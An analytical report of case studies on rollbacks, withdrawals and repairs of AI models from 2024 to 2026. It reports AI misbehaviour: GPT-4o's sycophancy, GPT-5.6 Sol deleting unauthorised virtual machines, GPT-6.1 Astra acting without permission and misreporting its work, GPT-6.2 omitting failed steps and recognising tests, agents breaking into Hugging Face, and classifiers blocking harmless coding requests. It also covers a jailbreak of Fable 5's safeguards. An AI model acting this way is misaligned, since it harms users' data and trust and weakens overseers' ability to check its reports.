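Rollback is the natural choice when an update introduces a fault, as happened when OpenAI's GPT-4o became overly flattering. Engineers don't need to understand the cause first, but rolling back doesn't help if the earlier versions have the same fault.

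A developer can also send only some requests to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this by rerouting the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to go wrong on the new model. Only one of three examples with maths and coding tasks showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Rerouting helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces, and the best way to pick the requests differed from one update to the next.

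The effects of editing the system prompt are hard to predict, even though it looks like the least disruptive repair. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool's system prompt to make answers shorter. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company reverted it after four days. An emergency edit would get far less testing. Customers who access the model directly and write their own system prompts would not receive the repair.

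Filters suit faults that engineers can describe precisely. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a system that quickly releases simple signatures matching known attacks, while changes to its detection models go through long and expensive quality checks. Several versions run side by side, so engineers can roll back a bad filter instantly. A classifier can also let a developer return a capable model to service without retraining it, and Anthropic's Fable 5 returned behind a new classifier. But the model itself can still produce the dangerous answer, so users who bypass the classifier will get it.

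Retraining is the only one of these repairs that can remove a fault from a model while keeping what the update improved, but it produces a new version that needs its own tests and staged release. A developer that has already rolled back has time to do this properly, whereas one that has left the faulty model online with only a hurried prompt edit is under more pressure to release the first fix that seems to work.

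## Case reports of rollbacks and reversals that developers chose

AI developers have rolled back or withdrawn several models and features without an order from a court or regulator. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the developers, who chose what to explain and had an interest in how their accounts sounded. The sample is also skewed, because a developer that quietly fixes a fault nobody outside has noticed leaves no case to study. In nearly all the cases below, users had already complained in public. The cases are therefore useful for seeing where a recovery stalled, but not for estimating how often models fail or how long a typical repair takes.

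### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users had the update for about five days, though the edited prompt made it less flattering towards the end.

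OpenAI cited this rollback to the Future of Life Institute, and it took about twice as long as the 12 hours in the institute's survey question. OpenAI may be faster now, but the case is a good reason to prepare a quick partial repair, like the prompt edit, for use while a full rollback is under way.

The fault came from training. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and trains it to favor answers that score well. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement). In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

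Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, since the users who had tried the model liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

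The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well. A larger test would not have helped because the evaluator was biased, which is also why Lonkar's naive rule kept accepting harmful updates. The testers' unease came from a different source than the ratings, so it deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested. But a company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out fine.

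OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, so no such test could block the launch. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

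OpenAI gave users two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more user testing before release and more control over the chatbot's personality. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says he had criticised that post as "relatively thin" and compares the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Neither explanation offers anything to people who had acted on the flattering version's advice or helps them find the affected conversations, although the second acknowledges that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

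Later evidence bears on some of OpenAI's promises more than others.

| Promise of May 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | The safety report for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes sycophancy results |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Separate safety documents for several incremental updates |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good | The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
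| Give testers' impressions more weight | Little that outsiders can check |
| Add an opt-in test phase "in some cases" | Too loosely worded to check |

The safety documents are system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's risks and test results. In December 2025 OpenAI released its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update of existing models and includes tests of deception, hallucination and mental health conversations. Later that month OpenAI released its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI now reports on many small updates, but it is hard to establish whether it reports on all of them, since outsiders may never learn of an unannounced one.

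OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o to an earlier, less flattering version was the right emergency measure. It removed the worst version but probably not the whole fault, since the earlier version was safe only compared with the one it replaced. Schechner (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, describes GPT-4o as controversial for its sycophancy and for real-world harms linked to some conversations.

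### Google's pause of images of people

Google had no earlier version to restore when Gemini's images of people went wrong in February 2024, because the feature was only three weeks old. Raghavan (2024) explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

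Users found the problem. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images went viral that week and that Google paused the generation of images of people on Thursday, 22 February. The rest of Gemini kept running. Few businesses are likely to have depended on such a new feature, which probably made it easier to pause. O'Brien and colleagues made the same observation about early withdrawals such as Microsoft's Tay.

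Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised and explained the cause in a post a day later. He promised extensive testing before the feature came back, but gave no date and no standard for the new version to meet. He would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive images, only that Google would act when it found a problem.

Google began restoring the feature on 28 August 2024, about six months after the pause. It used a newer image model, Imagen 3, in a staged release that started with paying subscribers in English. The case also shows that a quick withdrawal does not mean a quick recovery, since Google had switched off the images within a few days of the first wave of complaints.

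### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Faults in the serving software degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. These faults were much harder to notice than the problems with Gemini's images.

From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected only 0.8% of requests. A routine change to the company's load balancing on 29 August made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

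A change on 25 August introduced a second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The third fault came from removing a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024, after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They removed it in August 2025, when they fixed what they took to be the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. That bug then started to corrupt answers. Anthropic rolled back the change and switched to a slower but exact way of picking likely words. A recovery plan should probably list every temporary fix still in place and treat the removal of each one as a release that needs its own tests.

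Users had reported worse answers since early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also slowed the search because engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not reported. These rules protect users, and a developer that wants to keep them needs another way to find rare faults, such as running test questions through the live service all day.

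Anthropic told users about the problem while it was still working on it, but its first account was too optimistic. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from no later than 9 September that described the misrouting as resolved. The fix took another week to reach all of Anthropic's own platform. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) records that on 12 September the company added that the compiler bug also affected Opus 3. Anthropic published the full postmortem five days later. It could have avoided the error in the early notice by waiting for its own rollout to finish before calling the misrouting resolved.

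In the postmortem, the company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the live service, and faster debugging tools. In *Anthropic*, Willison welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliable service had taken "a notable hit".

Anthropic reverted its faulty system prompt instruction of April 2026 after four days rather than a month. This is encouraging, but a line in a prompt is much easier to find and remove than a compiler bug.

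### Grok's extremist posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a fault that nobody could miss. On 8 July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, a few days after Musk had promoted an update that would improve its answers, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

That evening xAI said it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It also froze Grok's account on X, but people could still chat with Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The faulty code had been live for 16 hours. Stopping the public posts first made sense because they reached people who had never chosen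 to use Grok. But keeping the private chat open was safe only if the fault did not affect it, which is hard to know within hours.

Late on Friday, xAI apologised and said that an outdated instruction had ended up in Grok's system prompt and led the chatbot to copy the tone of other posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault and that it had removed the instruction. Maginative quotes the company as saying it had also "refactored the entire system". Rewriting a whole system within days is a much bigger step than deleting a bad instruction, and it can introduce new faults.

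xAI called the episode an isolated incident, which is doubtful. In May 2025 it had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt for unprompted replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The same component had therefore failed twice in two months, which points to weak control over who can change the prompt and how xAI tests the result. A claim to have rebuilt the system does not settle whether that control improved.

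The four cases differ greatly in how long the fault lasted before the company acted.

| Case | Time from release to first repair or pause | How visible the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Less than a day | Public posts that anyone could read |
| GPT-4o | About three days | Flattery in most people's private chats |
| Gemini images | About three weeks, but days after the images went viral | Images that users shared |
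| Anthropic's misrouting | 30 days | Worse answers for a minority of users |

Technical difficulty explains some of this, but how visible the fault was probably explains more. Once Anthropic knew which change to roll back, it could do so as easily as xAI could delete an instruction. A developer that depends on public complaints will find a subtle fault late, so it gains more from better detection than from a faster rollback.

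### Removing a model that people want

Withdrawing a model can itself harm users. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Nothing had broken, and the company presumably saw the change as an upgrade. Users complained that GPT-5 felt "colder" and less helpful, and within about a day OpenAI let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had also made GPT-5's tone "warmer", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*, which cites CNBC.

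OpenAI was able to recover quickly because it could still run the old model. The company finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Schechner reports that one user, Brandon Estrella, started crying after learning about the plan.

Bringing GPT-4o back had a drawback, because people also associated the model with sycophancy and harm. Some users may have been attached to it partly because it agreed with them so readily. If so, their protests were poor evidence that the model was good for them, for much the same reason that the A/B test of April 2025 was poor evidence. But their distress was real, and people who had built routines or work around the model could fairly complain about losing it overnight. Making GPT-5 warmer was also risky, because warmth can become flattery, so a change of tone needs a sycophancy test as much as a new model does.

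The half-year between the reversal and the retirement gave users time to adjust, but it also prolonged any harm GPT-4o was doing. When a developer replaces a model for ordinary business reasons, it can avoid much of the disruption to users by announcing a date and keeping both versions available for a while. In an emergency it can't give notice, but it could decide in advance what to tell people who rely on the model emotionally and whom to refer them to. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers, but people who rely on a chatbot emotionally have no such agreement.

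### Usage resets after the GPT-5.6 Sol launch

OpenAI offered users a tangible remedy after problems with its 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and a redesigned product called ChatGPT Work. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes four problems the company identified in its first 24 hours of reading feedback. The most expensive settings were too easy to select, so some people used up their allowance quickly. The new desktop app hid familiar features, some tasks involving several agents worked less well than before, and plugins and other parts of the product had bugs.

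OpenAI kept the model in service. It reset everyone's usage limits for the affected products twice in one day and began changing the default settings. It also promised an update the following week that would return chats and projects to the sidebar and show people how much of their allowance they had used.

A reset suits this kind of loss because people who had wasted their allowance got it back without filing a claim. The developer gives up computing capacity instead of cash, and customers who leave the service get nothing from the reset. OpenAI used resets again when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Many subscribers had to wait for access, and an OpenAI manager offered them one saved reset for each day they waited, according to ZURB.

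Resets could not help with a more serious complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol. Two reports claimed that the model had irreversibly deleted users' data on its own initiative. An OpenAI employee wrote that they had never seen anything like it, but the company's system card described a similar case. A user had authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model could not find them, it picked three others without asking, shut down their running programs and force-deleted working files. It stopped only when the user objected, and then acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost.

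OpenAI found that such behaviour could be more pronounced when the system prompt told the model to be persistent. A customer can remove that instruction, which lowers the risk but does not fix the model. The problem of agents continuing without permission came up again a few months later, this time before release.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but news came out on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

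This was a near miss, and less disruptive than the GPT-4o episode. Internal tests found the fault before any user had the model, and GPT-6 Astra remained available, so OpenAI had nothing to restore. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. The company had also suspended training of its most powerful models that week, but The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the incident behind that suspension involved a different model.

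The cancellation is the best available evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to block a launch over a model's behaviour. As in April 2025, the new version looked better on other measures. It was less "lazy", meaning it gave up on tasks less often. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that stays within its instructions and one that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and this time OpenAI chose the first.

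This evidence is limited in two ways. OpenAI's tests had identified specific faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas in 2025 it had only a few testers' sense that something was off. The company may now block a launch over a fault its tests have identified but still release a model that only seems wrong to testers. It was also under heavy pressure in September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and accessed Australian government websites. Releasing another agent known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend, and OpenAI might decide differently under less pressure.

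On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. But part of the fault seems to have remained. According to the new system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might say it had finished a job without mentioning that one step had failed.

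According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI said it was investigating why GPT-6.2 was in one respect less honest than GPT-6 Astra, the model already in service. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 soon after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty. This may be defensible if GPT-6.2's omissions are rarer or less harmful than the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the cancelled model.

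OpenAI published the weakness, which at least gave customers a reason to check their agents' reports. Customers may need to check because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when someone was testing it, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

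## Case reports of recoveries that outsiders ordered or investigated

In June 2026 the US government decided when Anthropic had to withdraw two models and when it could bring them back. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which led to an independent investigation and a lawsuit by the state of California.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The Commerce Department placed both models under export controls on 12 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

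### From release to shutdown in three days

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, triggered the suspension by reporting a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The timeline combines Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and two IsDown status notices, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

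| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with administration officials |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export control order arrives |
| About 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension |
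| About 9:25 p.m. | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic therefore completed a worldwide withdrawal less than five hours after the order and about nine hours after the first deadline call. This is real evidence that it can withdraw a model quickly, and its answers to the Future of Life Institute did not provide such evidence. A withdrawal is easier than a rollback, though, because the older models are already running and only have to handle more traffic. It was a Friday night, and customers who watched the status page had about an hour's warning.

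### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any such transfer and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

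The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection may show a customer's location, but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the models shut down and knew that Anthropic could comply with the order no other way. The afternoon's phone call supports this reading, since officials had asked for a full takedown before they sent an order about foreigners. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. The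 government may have had both motives.

The government first eased the restriction on 26 June, when it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. This shows that a narrower restriction was possible. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. A developer with verified records of its business customers could offer such a list on the first day. This would not help individual subscribers, because the developer would still not know their nationality.

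It is also unclear whether the department had the power to issue the order. Export control experts told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the rules do not cover remote access to a model that stays on US servers. One expert said the department had never used this power before. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. A company facing possible criminal penalties can hardly keep a model online while its lawyers work out whether an order is valid, so a recovery plan has to provide for complying with an order before contesting it.

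### What customers had left

Most customers could fall back on older Claude models. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant the same day and pointed users to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. AWS told customers that Opus 4.8 was unaffected. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so not many businesses can have rebuilt a product around it. Those that had switched probably still had their old settings.

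Mythos 5 was harder to replace because its users had chosen it to find software flaws that weaker models miss. The NSA was one of those users and also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government's order had cut off one of its own agencies, which suggests that nobody had first checked who depended on the model.

### Refunds and included days

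Many subscribers had bought or upgraded a plan to try Fable 5. VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, reports that Anthropic emailed customers to offer a refund in proportion to their unused time. The offer covered only plans bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Customers had to cancel by 20 June to get the refund, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Forbes. The emails did not reach everyone, and 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026) describes users who had paid $220 and could get only about half back.

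How much customers got back also depended on where they lived, partly because of consumer law written for ordinary changes of mind. Anthropic already allows refunds within 14 days of purchase in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, reduced according to use. VTC News found that customers in the EU were more successful in getting money back, while some in the United States had received nothing after cancelling. These accounts rest largely on customers' posts, so they can't establish how many people Anthropic repaid.

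The offer also required people to give up their plan. A subscriber who had paid extra for Fable 5 but wanted to keep using Opus 4.8 would have needed a partial credit instead. Business customers may have had even less protection, since Tech Jacks Solutions warns that standard service agreements typically don't cover government-ordered suspensions.

Subscribers who stayed got some of the lost time back. Anthropic had originally planned to include Fable 5 in paid plans until about 23 June. After bringing the model back, it included it until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* points out that this was less than the original offer. Counting part days, subscribers would have had about 11 days in all instead of about two weeks. Hours before the deadline, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July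 (Android Authority, 2026), which brought the total to about 16 days. People who had cancelled to get a refund benefited from the extension only if they subscribed again.

### Whether the model had failed

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was anything to repair. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. In the demonstration it had reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

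Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known and planted flaws and asked it to fix the code. They then assembled its output by hand into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model less useful to defenders. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls.

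The government released little evidence, so its case is harder to assess. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). That would be much more serious than the bypass Moussouris described. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

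Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused officials' request to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that a source close to the company denied this, and that Anthropic claimed the government had explicitly approved the release. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a side in the dispute.

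Anthropic concedes slightly more in its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), than in its first. It acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but adds that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. It also acknowledges that the technique elicited a behaviour that is unlikely to be dangerous but that the safeguards normally block as a precaution.

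The bypass probably counts as an incident because it got past limits that Anthropic had set, even though no harm was reported. On the public evidence, it was minor, and withdrawing the model from everyone was disproportionate. The NSA may have seen something worse, but then the government would probably have demanded more than a block on one technique before Fable 5 returned.

### The repaired safeguards

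Anthropic trained a better safety classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, rather than retraining Fable 5. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with about 10% if the chance per attempt is 0.1%.

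Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to catch the attacker. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. It also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The larger limitation is that the figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different one.

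Before the suspension, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. The new classifier added in the repair made this worse by flagging harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gives no rate.

An invented example shows why that rate matters. Suppose 100 in a million coding requests use the attack technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of these attacks and 1% of harmless requests would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one in 100 blocked requests would be an attack. An official deciding whether a model can return to service could easily approve this classifier after seeing only the 99% figure.

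Anthropic softens the effect by notifying the user when it blocks a request and sending the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A programmer with a harmless request still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. But Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. A blocked user might therefore get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. This would be acceptable if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 alone can do. It also suggests that the new classifier did more to settle the dispute than to reduce the danger.

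### Testing and terms

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The judgment of government testers is better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The finding is also awkward for the government, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can't have been what made Fable 5 safe enough to return.

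The terms covered much more than the fault. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

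The conditions seem to have changed during the negotiations. On the first weekend, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing anything. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month, which also gave it a strong reason to settle. The terms may therefore reflect bargaining power as much as a judgment about what would make the model safe.

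Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could name the organisations that would use it. It remained limited to approved US organisations after the controls ended. Fable 5 came back for everyone at once, so Anthropic could not measure the new false alarms in a small group first.

### Why the cloud partners came back later

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". It did not explain the difference in timing. Presumably each partner had to switch the model back on in its own systems and connect the new classifier.

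The gap was shorter for some customers than this suggests. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that an engineer in Japan got an answer from the model on AWS at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time on 1 July, through a route for US regions. Requests through the worldwide route failed, once with an error about data retention, and another interface did not recognise the model. Unlike other Claude models in GitHub Copilot, Fable 5 needs stored data for its classifiers, so a partner's storage settings may also have to be correct before a model returns.

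AWS listed the model as active in five regions at the time. A customer who relied on that list could have moved work back to Fable 5 and seen it fail. A developer should send test requests through every route its customers use, including partners' routes, before declaring a return complete.

### A proposed scale for jailbreak severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no common way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

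| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

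The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. This prevents a developer from downgrading a serious finding after scoring, but it doesn't protect against a low initial score. The capability gain score matters most, because if it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

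The bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, and would score much higher if the NSA was right that the guardrails could be removed entirely. From the scale, both sides could have seen that the first test to run was to give the same task to other public models and compare the results, although the scale would not have settled the dispute. That test would be more convincing if someone other than the developer chose the models and scored the answers.

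The draft does not tie its severity levels to withdrawing a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. A developer and a regulator would still need to agree on the level at which a model goes offline and what must change before it returns.

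### Preparing to switch models

Suppliers and advisers responded by telling customers to plan for the sudden loss of a model. Vercel, a company whose AI Gateway passes requests to many developers' models, restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) warned Vercel's customers that the new classifiers might block routine coding and advised them to set up fallback models. If the first model can't serve a request, the gateway then sends it to the next model on the customer's list.

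Info-Tech Research Group told IT managers in its *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) that releases of leading models now resemble negotiated deployments and that their plans should reflect this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need controls to establish their AI users' nationality. Some European lawmakers went further and called for the EU to reduce its dependence on American models.

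This is evidence that customers had advice and tools for following it, but it doesn't show how many acted on it. Many may have done nothing, since Opus 4.8 was enough for them during the 19 days.

The right fallback depends on which models could become unavailable. Another Claude model was enough in June because the order covered only two models, and it is the easiest substitute to test. If a government order or an outage made all of Anthropic's models unavailable, a customer would need a second developer's model, with its own prompts, contract and data rules. A second American developer might face the same kind of order, since OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that same month. A hospital or bank that can't tolerate this risk could keep an open-weight model on its own computers for essential tasks and accept lower quality during the disruption.

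Customers should also decide in advance which tasks may switch to another model automatically. Switching is harmless for a blocked question about a spreadsheet. If an agent is halfway through changing a live database, it is safer to stop and let a person restart the job, because the new model may misread what the old one has already done.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not a public product, so no customers needed a fallback. Recovery from such an incident means stopping every agent involved, telling the victim what the agents accessed, and confirming that the next evaluation will stay within its limits.

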